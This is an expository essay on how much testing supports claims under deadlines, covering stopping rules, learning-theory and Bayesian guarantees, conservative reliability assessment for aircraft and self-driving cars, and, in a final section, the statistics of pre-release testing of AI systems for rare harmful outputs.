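Fitzpatrick's passenger wants to know how far she can rely on a verdict today. Statisticians usually answer such questions by saying how much data is enough to support a claim and how likely the claim is to be wrong anyway. Many of them see little use in a guarantee without these numbers. Santhanam and Anantharam (2012) write in *Agnostic insurability of model classes* that practitioners often frown on an estimator if nobody can bound its rate of convergence, either in advance or from the sample, because there may be no way to tell how good a given estimate is.

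Success in the limit is only a *pointwise guarantee*, since the wait may differ from world to world. A *uniform guarantee* gives one sample size that is enough in every allowed world, up to a stated error and probability. Santhanam, Anantharam and colleagues (2014), in *Data derived weak universal compression*, point out that with a pointwise guarantee, how well an estimator is doing depends on what we are trying to estimate. The ornithologist likewise could work out how many ravens are enough only if she already knew where the first white one was.

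A *stopping rule* is weaker than a fixed sample size, but it still signals when to stop, based on the data and with a stated chance of being wrong afterwards. It may be impossible to know beforehand how long that will take.

We can get all three kinds of guarantee from a coin by changing what we assume about it. Unlike in the raven problem, we assume that each flip has the same chance of heads and doesn't depend on the others.

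| What we know beforehand | Question | Best available guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of heads is at most 40% or at least 60% | Which side does the coin favour? | A fixed sample size |
| The chance of heads is not exactly 50% | Which side does the coin favour? | A stopping rule |
| Nothing more | Is the coin fair? | Success in the limit |

In the first case, we can flip the coin 101 times and go by the majority, which is right with at least 97% probability. In the second, no fixed number of flips is enough, because the chance of heads might be 50.0001%. But the flips themselves will eventually show which side the coin favours.

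In the third case, we can answer "fair" whenever the share of heads after n flips is within 1/∛n of one half. That margin is ten percentage points after 1,000 flips and one point after a million. It shrinks slowly enough that a fair coin's share of heads eventually stays inside it with probability 1. Because the margin shrinks toward zero, any biased coin's share eventually stays outside it, also with probability 1. But we can never declare "fair" final, because a small enough bias could still be undetected.

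### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an engineer tests a device repeatedly, and each test independently fails with probability p. The probability that n tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, the probability of 3,000 passes in a row is just under 5%. So after 3,000 passes in a row, either the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 or an event with at most a 5% chance has occurred.

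To find the number of tests n needed to exclude a rate p with 95% confidence, we set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For p = 0.001, the exact number is 2,995. Excluding a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% only raises the number from 2,995 to 4,603.

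The 95% describes the procedure. Among devices with a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000, no more than 5% would pass this test. A device that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on what share of the factory's devices are bad.

The ornithologist can use the same formula on 1 June. If her 400 black ravens were a random sample of all ravens, she can print, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 raven in 130 is not black. This is the first claim she has been able to make by her deadline with a stated chance of error. It is weaker than "all ravens are black", which she still cannot claim in this way however many black ravens she examines.

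She also has to defend the assumption that her sample is random. If all the white ravens live on one island and she never went there, she could examine 4 million black ravens without learning anything about the white ones.

### Choosing among many hypotheses

An inquirer often wants to choose among many hypotheses instead of testing one. Suppose the ornithologist has 1,000 candidate rules for predicting a raven's colour from where it lives, and knows that one of them is always right. She examines m ravens at random and picks any rule that predicted all their colours correctly. How large must m be for her rule to be wrong about at most 1% of ravens?

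A rule that is wrong more often than some rate ε predicts m random ravens correctly with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, exactly as with clean tests. But with many bad rules, one of them may pass by luck. The chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If H is the set of rules and |H| the number of them, this sum is at most |H| × (1 − ε)^m, which is less than |H| × e^(−εm). To keep it below a chosen failure probability δ, it is enough to have

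m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 991 ravens. With a single rule, ln|H| is zero and the formula reduces to the rule of three. A million rules would require 1,682 ravens, so making the set a thousand times larger adds only 691.

The bound doesn't guarantee that she will have found the right rule, because another rule that is wrong about one raven in a million would probably have passed too. It also relies on one of the rules being always right, which Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls a very strong assumption. Without that assumption, she can only aim for a rule whose error rate is close to that of the best rule in the set. A standard bound for this is 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², or about 212,000 ravens for the same numbers. Even then, if her best rule is wrong about 40% of ravens, the guarantee allows her to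 end up with one that is wrong about 41%.

Statistical learning theory extends this second kind of guarantee to infinite sets of rules. A set is *learnable* if, for each choice of ε and δ, a single sample size works for every distribution of the data. Sterkenburg explains that this holds exactly when the set has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of cases that rules in the set can label in every possible way. For example, the set of rules that predict white north of some latitude and black south of it has a VC dimension of 1, because these rules can give a single place either colour but can't make one place black and a more southern one white.

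Sterkenburg takes these results to support a preference for simple sets of rules, because a smaller VC dimension gives a better guarantee. He adds that the guarantee is relative to the set. With a simpler set, the ornithologist can know sooner that she has nearly the best rule in it, but the simplification may have removed all the good rules. She has to use what she already believes about ravens to decide how far to simplify.

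### Looking at the data before stopping

A fixed sample size gives the stated confidence only if the results don't lead anyone to change it. Suppose the engineer plans 3,000 tests to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and one test fails. A plan made at the start to run about 4,740 tests and allow one failure would also have given 95% confidence. So she runs another 1,740 tests, sees no more failures and wrongly claims 95% confidence.

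But she has given a bad device two chances to pass. If the failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the device passes the first round about 5.0% of the time and fails the first but passes the second about 2.6% of the time, so her real chance of a false claim is about 7.6%. More extensions would raise it further.

In the late 1960s, the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling developed tests that let the user look at the data after every observation for as long as she likes. The *power* of a test is its chance of rejecting a false hypothesis. Theirs are *tests of power one* because they eventually reject a false hypothesis with probability 1. If the hypothesis is true, the test has at most a small chance, such as 5%, of ever rejecting it, and it runs for ever if it doesn't.

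We can use a bet to build a test of this kind for a fair coin. A gambler starts with £1 and divides all his money between heads and tails before each flip. He doubles what he put on the side that comes up and loses the rest. After k heads in n flips, he puts a share (k + 1)/(n + 2) of his money on heads, following Laplace's rule of succession. We reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair if his money ever reaches £20.

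If the coin is fair, his average wealth stays at £1 however he divides his money. His chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because otherwise he could plan to quit at £20 and average more than £1. If the coin is biased, his bets come to match the bias, and his money grows past any limit with probability 1.

If every flip is heads, he reaches £20 at the eighth flip. It takes about 280 flips if 60% are heads, about 40,000 if 51% are, and more than 5 million if 50.1% are. The wait has no upper limit, so someone who has flipped the coin a million times without a rejection still can't tell whether it is fair or only slightly biased.

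Refutable hypotheses behaved this way in the raven problem, except that a small chance of error now takes the place of proof. Such a test suits someone who is happy to carry on as long as the hypothesis is true, rather than someone waiting for permission to start. For example, a factory manager may only want to know if a machine has started producing too many faulty parts.

The same bet gives the stopping rule for a coin we know is not fair. We wait until the gambler reaches £20, then name the side that has come up more often. With a fair coin, we would stop with mostly tails at most 2.5% of the time, and with a coin that favours heads this is even less likely. The rule therefore names the wrong side at most 2.5% of the time. It will eventually stop because we have assumed that the coin isn't fair.

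### Making the last mistake and knowing it

Wu and Santhanam (2020), in *Prediction with Eventual Almost Sure Guarantees*, give a general account of when a stopping rule is available. In their framework, a learner makes one prediction after another about the next observation or about the process that generates the data. The learner knows only that this process belongs to a certain class. They define three standards, where η is a small probability:

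- A class is *η-predictable* if there are a method and a sample size n such that, for every process in the class, the chance of any error after n observations is at most η.
- A class is *eventually almost surely predictable* if some method makes only finitely many errors with probability 1, for every process in the class.
- A class is *eventually almost surely learnable* if, for every η above zero, there is a method with a stopping rule that stops with probability 1 and leaves a chance of less than η of any later error, for every process in the class.

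A method can make only finitely many errors if we can cover the class with a sequence of pieces, each contained in the next and each with its own fixed sample size for any η. The learner moves to larger pieces as the data come in. If the question is whether a coin is fair, piece k could contain the fair coin and every coin whose chance of heads differs from one half by at least 1/k. Every coin belongs to some piece, and once the learner reaches that piece, it uses a sample size large enough for that coin.

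To know when its errors are over, the learner must also be able to tell from the data that the truth lies in the current piece. When observations are independent draws from one distribution, Wu and Santhanam prove that a stopping rule exists exactly when the class can be divided into pieces that meet this condition as well. The coin example fails the condition because, if the coin is fair, no amount of data can rule out a bias smaller than 1/k.

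Their second example comes from Santhanam and Anantharam's earlier work on insurance. In each period, a customer loses a whole number of pounds, drawn from an unknown distribution. The insurer has to name an amount that the next loss won't exceed. He may watch for as long as he likes before selling a policy, but he can't withdraw once he has started.

Suppose the insurer knows only that the losses have some maximum. If he always names the largest loss so far, he is wrong only when a new record occurs. A fixed maximum allows only finitely many records, so he makes finitely many errors.

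But no stopping rule can tell him when it is safe to start. Suppose he starts after 1,000 periods without a loss, and the customer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a huge loss in each period and otherwise loses nothing. The first 1,000 periods are free of losses with a probability of about 99%, so the insurer probably starts. The huge loss then almost certainly occurs within the first million periods. We can work out in advance every amount he will name over those periods as long as there are no losses, and choose the huge loss to be larger than all of them. So his chance of being wrong after he starts is about 99%. The same argument works for any other rule, because it must have him start after some number of periods without a loss in case the customer never has one.

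Santhanam and Anantharam call a distribution *deceptive* if other distributions in the class are as close to it as we like but allow losses of a completely different size. Here, the distribution with no losses is deceptive. They prove that the insurer can start safely, with whatever positive chance of error he chooses, if and only if the class contains no deceptive distribution. If he knew that no loss could exceed £1 million, for example, he could name that amount from the first day.

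The chance of error in these definitions is calculated for the whole plan, before any data are seen. Wu and Santhanam note that a small chance of error given the data at the moment of stopping, whatever they were, would be a much stronger guarantee. With the gambler's test, a fair coin leads to a rejection no more than 5% of the time, but every such rejection is wrong. Somebody who has just seen a rejection would like to know how likely it is to be wrong, and she can't work that out from the 5% alone.

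*Prediction with Finitely many Errors Almost Surely* (Wu and Santhanam, 2021) leaves open which classes allow a stopping rule when the observations are not independent draws. This limits the theory's use when one test affects the next, as with a device that wears out.

An older example shows that a test can succeed eventually without a stopping rule. In 1973 the information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether a coin's chance of heads is a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers). No finite set of flips could settle this, because there are rational and irrational numbers arbitrarily close to any value. Yet Cover found a test that makes only finitely many errors for every rational chance, and for all irrational ones except a set of total length zero. Someone using the test can never be sure that it has made its last error. *Prediction and Learning with eventual almost sure guarantees*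 (Santhanam, 2020) quotes Cover as writing that this was "not a fault of the test" but a feature of the problem.

*Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) examines which sets of rational numbers a computer program can recognise in this way. Its procedure first settles on the right rational number and then follows a computation that may change its answer finitely many times, as in Putnam's trial-and-error machines. No signal comes, because neither the flips nor the computation need ever show that the latest answer is the last.

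### Generating sentences of an unknown language

A fixed sample size, a stopping rule and bare convergence also appear in a problem without probabilities. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask when a program can produce new sentences of a language it knows only from examples, a question prompted by large language models. As in Gold's setting, there is a list of candidate languages, but here each is an infinite set of strings. An adversary presents all the strings of one language in any order. After each string, the program has to output another from that language that hasn't appeared yet, but it doesn't have to identify the language.

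Gold showed that for some simple collections of languages, no learner can identify every language in the collection. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible whenever the candidate languages can be put in a numbered list.

If the list is finite, the program needs only a fixed number of examples. Let t be one more than the largest finite number of strings that any group of languages on the list shares. Once the program has seen t different strings, the languages that still fit the data share at least t strings, so they must share infinitely many. The program can safely output any shared string that hasn't appeared.

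Even with two candidates, identifying the language can be harder than generating from it. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, one language contains all strings and the other only those of even length. As with {1} and {1, 2} earlier, no number of examples is sure to reveal which language it is. But the program can generate correctly from the start by sticking to strings of even length.

For some infinite lists of languages, a program can signal when it has identified the right one, even though no number of examples fixed beforehand is always enough. Suppose that for each number k, the list contains two languages that share exactly k strings, and every string in them begins with k. For k = 3, both languages contain 3-1, 3-2 and 3-3. One also contains 3-x, 3-xx and so on, and the other contains 3-y, 3-yy and so on. Any string beyond the three shared ones belongs to only one of the two languages.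 Since k can be any number, we can't fix a sufficient number of examples beforehand. But the program can read k from the first string and stop after k + 1 different strings.

For other lists, the program succeeds without any signal. Let one language contain every string of a's. For each n, let another contain the strings of up to n a's, together with every string of n a's followed by one or more b's. A program always ends up generating correctly if it adds an a to the longest string so far until a b appears, and after that adds a b to the longest string containing a b.

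Suppose the program announced that it would make no more errors after seeing a, aa, aaa and so on up to m a's. If the language contains every string of a's, the program's next output must be a longer string of a's. But the same examples could come from the language with n = m, where every remaining string contains a b, so that output would be an error. No program can therefore make this announcement reliably.

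*Generation through the Lens of Learning Theory* (Jiaxun Li, Vinod Raman and Ambuj Tewari, 2024) works out which collections have a fixed sample size. It also defines an intermediate standard, under which the number of different strings needed may depend on the language but not on the order in which they appear. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, 2024) proves that every numbered list of languages meets this standard. In the example with a's and b's, the number is at most n + 1, because a b must have appeared by then. This is stronger than the pointwise guarantee, but a user who doesn't know n still can't use the number to decide when to trust the output.

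Generation is easier than identification partly because its requirements are weaker. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program may end up producing strings from an ever narrower part of the language, which they compare to the tendency of some generative models to lose variety. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei, later showed that another program can avoid this and cover a substantial share of the language. But that program succeeds only in the limit, so it gives users no indication of when its output has become reliable.

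### When no uniform guarantee exists

Someone who accepts only uniform guarantees has to give up on some important questions. The best-known dispute over this is about causal discovery, which means inferring what causes what from non-experimental data.

Suppose a drug helps patients, but doctors mostly give it to those who are already very ill. The drug makes these patients more likely to recover, and their poor health makes them less likely to. If the two effects cancelled exactly, patients who took the drug would recover at the same rate as the others, and the drug would seem useless. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed methods that assume such exact cancellations don't occur, an assumption they call *faithfulness*. Given faithfulness, if the drug and recovery are not associated at all, the drug has no effect.

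A method can use this to succeed in the limit when there is no association. It returns "no effect" if the observed association is within some margin of zero, and otherwise withholds judgement. The margin shrinks slowly as the number of records grows.

James Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Larry Wasserman showed in *Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003) that the guarantee for such methods is only pointwise. When there may be unmeasured causes, such as how ill the patients were, no statistical procedure can test for a causal effect with a sample size that works in every allowed case. This is because faithfulness rules out causal influences that cancel exactly but allows ones that nearly cancel.

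For example, suppose the association is the sum of the drug's effect, 0.5, and the bias from how ill the patients were, −0.499. The association is then 0.001. With 10,000 records, chance alone typically moves the observed association by about 0.01, so these data would look just like data on a useless drug. We would need several million records to detect an association of 0.001, and for any number of records, a closer cancellation would hide the effect again. The same argument rules out a stopping rule for reliably concluding that a drug has no effect, because the data that led us to stop could almost as easily have come from a drug with a large effect.

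Robins and his co-authors called the implications for observational studies controversial. One might conclude that nobody should infer causes from such data. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson replied in their 2012 paper on flipping conclusions that we should then prefer methods that reverse their verdicts no more than necessary. But that preference doesn't give a doctor with 10,000 records an upper bound on the chance that the current verdict is wrong.

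In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), Jiji Zhang and Spirtes instead assumed that associations are either zero or larger than some minimum. They showed that standard methods then have uniform guarantees for a common class of linear models, even if we don't know which events came first. If the doctor can assume that no real association is smaller than 0.05, her 10,000 records are enough to tell a real association from zero.

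She may not be justified in assuming this. Caroline Uhler and colleagues, in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (2013), calculated how often the stronger assumption fails if the strengths of the causal connections are chosen at random. It failed surprisingly often, and in large networks of variables it could fail for almost every choice. Actual causal strengths needn't be random, so the assumption may still hold for a real drug, but the doctor needs to support it with what she knows about the drug rather than adopt it for technical convenience.

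She could also run a randomised trial. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, how ill the patients are can't systematically affect who takes it or cancel out its effect. A trial of known size then limits the error in the estimated effect, whatever the unmeasured causes are. For some questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer, nobody could ethically run such a trial, so researchers have to rely on assumptions about the records they have.

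### Claiming less or assuming more

In all these cases, a known stopping time requires an extra assumption. The engineer could say when she had found all the faults if she knew the longest possible gap between them. The doctor gets a sample size if she rules out near-cancellation, and the insurer gets a starting date if he knows the largest possible loss. If one of these assumptions is false, the guarantee fails, and nothing in the data collected so far shows this.

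The alternative is to claim less, and an example from Wu and Santhanam shows how much this can help. Points fall at random on a line from 0 to 1. Those below an unknown cut-off are labelled 1, and the rest are labelled 0. The learner predicts each label before seeing it. After m points, the gap between the nearest points on either side of the cut-off has an average length of about 2/(m + 1). The learner can only guess the label of a new point that falls in this gap. The gap shrinks so slowly that points keep falling in it forever, so no method can guarantee only finitely many mistakes for every cut-off.

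But the learner can see how long the gap is. Once it is shorter than 0.01, she knows that less than 1% of future points will fall in it, so she will be wrong less than 1% of the time. She can therefore tell when her mistakes have become rare, though they will never end. Wu and Santhanam prove that something similar holds for every way of dividing the points that ordinary probability theory can handle. For any target error rate and any confidence level below 100%, there is a stopping rule that signals, with that confidence, when the learner's error rate has fallen below the target for good.

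The rule of three likewise replaces "never fails" with "fails less than once in 1,000 tests". For many purposes the weaker claim is almost as useful, since a publisher can accept a field guide that is wrong about one raven in 1,000. The difference matters more if a single failure would be a disaster, or if people will use the device so often that even rare failures are bound to happen.

Making a weaker claim doesn't guarantee an answer by a given date either. If the ornithologist wants to print that fewer than 1 raven in 1,000 is not black, she needs 2,995 black ravens, and by 1 June she has 400. She knows she needs 2,595 more, but the guide goes to press anyway, and she still has to decide what to put in it.

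## Deciding by probabilities and costs without knowing that the verdict is final

The ornithologist can decide what to print by comparing the expected cost of each choice. Suppose that leaving out "all ravens are black" would lose the publisher £1,000 in sales, while printing it would cost £10,000 in corrections if someone later found a white raven. If she thinks there is a 4% chance of such a discovery, printing has an expected cost of £400, so she should print the sentence. If she thinks the chance is 20%, the expected cost is £2,000, so she should leave it out.

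The Bayesian answer to the deadline complaint is that she can decide using a probability for each possibility and a loss for each outcome, both of which she can state on 1 June. She doesn't need to know whether her verdict has converged. With a probability to start from, she can also work out how likely a claim is to be false given the data she has seen, which she couldn't learn from the 5% error rate of the gambler's test.

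But she needs a reason to put the chance at 4% instead of 20%, and if Fitzpatrick is right, efficient convergence can't be that reason.

### When another test is worth its cost

An inquirer without a deadline also has to decide when to stop. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on industrial quality control at Columbia University and developed methods for deciding after each observation whether to take another. The theory of *optimal stopping* grew partly out of that work. Its rule is to stop when acting now has a lower expected loss than the best plan that includes further testing.

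Suppose an engineer has a device that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good device never fails a test, and a bad one fails each test with probability 10%. Each test costs £100. Scrapping the device costs £10,000, and releasing a bad one costs £110,000.

Another test helps only if the device is bad and fails it, in which case she scraps the device and saves £100,000. If b is the current probability that the device is bad, this happens with probability b/10, so the test is worth £10,000 × b. That exceeds its £100 cost when b is above 1%. She only has to look one test ahead, because every clean test lowers b, so once a test isn't worth its cost, no later one will be.

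After n clean tests, b is 0.9^n/(1 + 0.9^n), which first falls below 1% at the 44th test. Her best plan is to scrap the device if it fails a test and release it after 44 clean tests. The expected cost of this plan is about £8,200, compared with £10,000 for scrapping the device untested and £55,000 for releasing it untested.

When she releases the device, there is still about a 1% chance that it is bad. She stops testing because further tests would cost more than they are worth. If releasing a bad device cost £1 million more than scrapping it, instead of £100,000 more, she would want 66 clean tests before releasing it. If each test cost £1,000, no amount of testing would pay and she should scrap the device at once.

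The calculation is easy because she knows how often a bad device fails. Usually she won't know this, and the result will then depend much more on the probabilities she starts with.

### One clean record and three decisions

Suppose instead that she gives a prior probability q to "this device never fails" and spreads the rest evenly over failure rates from 0 to 1. If we average the clean-test formula, (1 − p)^n, over all failure rates p from 0 to 1, we get 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "never fails" after n clean tests is

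q / (q + (1 − q)/(n + 1)).

If the device can fail, the chance that its next use fails is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. The overall chance is therefore one minus the probability above, all divided by n + 2.

Three engineers who start with different values of q and see the same 999 clean tests reach these conclusions:

| Prior probability of "never fails" | Probability after 999 clean tests | Chance that the next use fails | Expected failures in a million uses |
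|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 |
| 1% | 91% | 1 in 11,000 | about 90 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,001 | about 999 |

All three engineers have done the arithmetic correctly, but if a million uses would earn £50,000 and each failure would cost £1,000, only the one who started at 50% should release the device. If the same uses would earn £200,000, the engineer who started at 1% should release it as well.

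The expected number of failures can also be misleading. For the engineer who started at 50%, it is about 1, but that average combines a 99.9% chance that the device never fails with a 0.1% chance that it fails about 1,000 times on average. If her company could survive one failure but not 1,000, she has to consider the loss from 1,000 failures separately instead of multiplying the average by £1,000.

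### Where the data are thinnest

Passing all 999 tests is strong evidence against a high failure rate. A device that fails once in 100 uses would pass them all only about 4 times in 100,000. But a device that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass them all 99% of the time, so passing barely changes the engineers' prior odds between that device and one that never fails, even though the first would fail about ten times in a million uses.

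An even spread is a strong opinion about this device, though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. It implies that if the device can fail at all, there is a 99.9% chance that its failure rate is above 1 in 1,000. Such a device would probably have failed by now, so 999 clean tests raise the probability of "never fails" from 1% to 91%. If the engineer had spread the other 99% evenly over rates between 0 and 1 in 1,000, the same tests would have raised it only to 1.6%, and she would expect about 410 failures instead of 90.

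Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that Bayesian assessors often choose a prior because it seems plausible or is mathematically convenient, and so add assumptions they can't justify. These assumptions may do no harm when data are plentiful, but with few or no failures, the conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to them.

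The common reply that the data will eventually swamp the prior offers only another guarantee in the limit. *Essays on Learning and Induction* explains that if two people's priors give probability zero to the same events, both are certain that their probabilities will merge as they share more observations. But the engineer who started at 1% needs about 9,900 clean tests to reach the estimate of one failure that her colleague reached after 999. The engineer who started at zero needs about a million, and she still thinks the device is certain to fail one day.

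### Worlds to which the prior gives no weight

If the device never fails, the engineer who initially gave that possibility zero probability will never believe it. Yet she is certain that her probabilities will converge to the truth, because she gives zero probability to the only case in which they won't.

Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this is a general fault in Bayesian accounts of rationality. A theorem that David Freedman published in 1963 shows that any prior gives probability zero to the set of chance hypotheses on which it would fail to converge. That set may still be enormous. For example, someone who is certain that a coin lands heads one time in three will converge to the truth only if that is the coin's actual bias, but she gives probability zero to every other bias.

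With a coin, she is practically guaranteed to converge to the true bias, whatever it is, if she gives some probability to every range of biases, however narrow. But Belot reports that when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, typical priors fail to converge for typical hypotheses about its chances. "Typical" here has a topological meaning, like Lin's "negligible".

Formal learning theorists require a method to succeed in every allowed world. When the ornithologist asks whether only finitely many swans are black, without assuming that one colour or the other eventually runs out, every method fails on some possible stream of swans. If she is a Bayesian, there are streams on which her probability never settles on the truth, but she gives those streams a total probability of zero. She is therefore as sure of success as she would be with a coin. Belot calls this certainty arrogant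 and objects that Bayesianism requires it.

A Bayesian who worries about neglected worlds can sometimes choose a prior that covers them. John Earman conjectured that if any method reliably settles a question, so does some method that updates by Bayes' theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cory Juhl proved this in 1997 for problems where each observation has only two possible results, and the general case is still open. For the device, any q above zero is enough, but that doesn't help an engineer choose between 1% and 50%, since both priors converge.

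*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) replies to Belot that we can largely defuse his concerns by considering large but finite numbers of observations. This seems right for someone who has to act. If the engineer had initially given the world in which the device never fails a probability of one in a billion instead of zero, she would no longer exclude it, but after 999 clean tests she would still expect about 999 failures. The excluded worlds undermine her certainty about the long run, but her decision today depends much more on how she divides her probability among the worlds she does consider.

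### Fixing only part of the prior

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others who study safety-critical software have developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor states only the parts of her prior that she can defend. Many complete priors agree with those parts, and she uses the one that gives the worst result for the claim she wants to make.

Suppose the engineer can defend a 50% probability that the device never fails, but no particular way of spreading the other 50% over possible failure rates. She looks for the spread that gives the most expected failures after 999 clean tests. This worst case puts the whole 50% on a rate of about 1.28 in 1,000, because the tests almost rule out much higher rates and much lower ones produce few failures. A device with that rate had a 28% chance of passing every test, so the probability of that rate falls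 only from 50% to 22%. Such a device would fail about 1,280 times in a million uses, so she should allow for about 280 expected failures, whereas the even spread gave her about 1. She would need about 280,000 clean tests to bring the worst case down to 1.

If she can defend only a 1% probability that the device never fails, the worst case after 999 clean tests is about 2,600 failures. If she can't defend any part of her prior, the worst case is a million failures. The priors she then has to consider include one that gives probability 1 to the device failing almost every time, and no run of clean tests can change that probability.

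Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the clean-test formula to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues instead fixed the prior probability that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, and assumed the worst case for the rest of the prior distribution.

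The cars need 69 million miles if that probability is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. Under the worst prior in both cases, the cars are either exactly 100 times safer than human drivers or very slightly more dangerous. At 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the miles have to slightly more than double them. At 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the miles have to multiply them by 171.

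RAND's 95% describes the test procedure, as it did for the engineer's clean tests. The Bayesian 95% is a lower limit on the probability that this fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, given the prior judgement. Calculating expected loss requires a probability of this second kind.

Being conservative about the rest of the prior can greatly increase the number of clean runs needed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask how many clean runs would justify a 99% probability that the next 46 runs will also be clean. With a prior spread evenly over all failure rates, the software needs 4,602. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those three probabilities,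 the software needs 46,861 clean runs. If there has been a failure, some ways of dividing the range make the claim impossible to justify, however many clean runs follow.

Salako and Muhammad interpret the method as a decision rule: the assessor accepts the software if the worst-case probability of success is high enough and otherwise rejects it. This suits a regulator who must defend an approval to people with different opinions. However, the assessor may also reject software that nearly everyone would accept using their own complete prior.

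### Where the fixed part comes from

The worst case is the worst only among the priors the assessor allows. If the 90% that Zhao and colleagues assumed should have been 10%, 69 million miles are too few, and the assessor won't discover the mistake from those miles.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest two ways one might support such a number for aircraft software. The standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and they think these are meant to give confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. One way is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met the objectives would ever suffer a failure. The other is to count how many such systems have been in service without one. They admit that both approaches have weaknesses. For instance, a system that hasn't failed yet may still have a fault.

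Their argument also shows why this number matters so much. An aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, but flight tests before certification might supply only 1,000. Suppose certifiers can defend a 90% probability that the software is free of faults. After 1,000 flights without a failure, the worst-case probability that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures is 97.4%, but for the whole life of the type it is barely above 90%. Rushby and colleagues therefore propose that certifiers ask only for enough confidence to cover a short first period with a small fleet, for example six months, and then use that experience to justify the next six. Each step can look safe enough, but the worst case, as judged at the start, is still that about one such type in ten will eventually fail.

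Experience from one setting may also count for less in another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car with a clean record in winter and an assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less evidence about summer, because the assessor's confidence in the comparison limits how much winter driving can show.

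A cautious prior also does not make up for poor records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can fail either by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log counts failures without recording their type, even an assessor who tries to use it conservatively may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

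## What finite testing before release can show about an AI system

Suppose a company must decide today whether to release an AI system that answers written questions. One condition is that the system must never explain how to make a chemical weapon. Testers have asked it how to do so in 3,000 different ways, and it has refused every time. The company is in the ornithologist's position on 1 June. Like "all ravens are black", the claim "this system will never do X in use" is refutable but not verifiable.

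Unlike the sequence of ravens, a system's working life ends. If the company checks every answer during the first year, it will know by the end of that year whether the system gave the explanation. But it has to decide on the release before the year begins. So the difficulty comes from the deadline and would remain even if everyone knew how long people would use the system.

If the system gives the explanation even once during testing, the claim that it never does is false, and later refusals by the same version don't change that. The company may still release the system if the failure does little harm or if only a very determined search could produce it. Tests that find no failures can't prove that the system never gives the explanation, but they can support the weaker claim that failures are rare.

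### Three hundred million clean tests

A system's failures need to be rarer the more people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models process billions every day.

At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100 million means ten failures a day. By the clean-test formula, the company would need about 300 million clean tests to exclude a rate that high with 95% confidence. Users would send that many queries in about seven hours. After 3,000 clean tests, the company can exclude only rates above about 1 in 1,000, and a rate just below that would mean nearly a million failures a day.

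The formula also implies that the number of tests has to exceed the number of uses they cover. To show with 95% confidence that a system will fail less than once, on average, in its next billion uses, the company needs about three billion tests without a failure.

The company may need far fewer tests if it knows where failures can occur. Suppose only 1 query in 10,000 is about dangerous chemicals, and the system can fail only on those. An overall failure rate of 1 in 100 million then means a rate of 1 in 10,000 among those queries, and 30,000 tests of that kind without a failure are enough to exclude it. But if a request for help with a short story can bring out the same information, these tests do not measure that risk.

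Repeating the same tests doesn't help much either. If the company asks each of its 3,000 questions 100,000 times, it gets 300 million answers, but it learns only about those 3,000 questions. If 1 question in 10,000 has a wording that always defeats the system's safeguards, a random set of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them, however often the company repeats the set.

### What aircraft and car engineers found

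Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. A common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that such requirements had prompted the 1993 paper.

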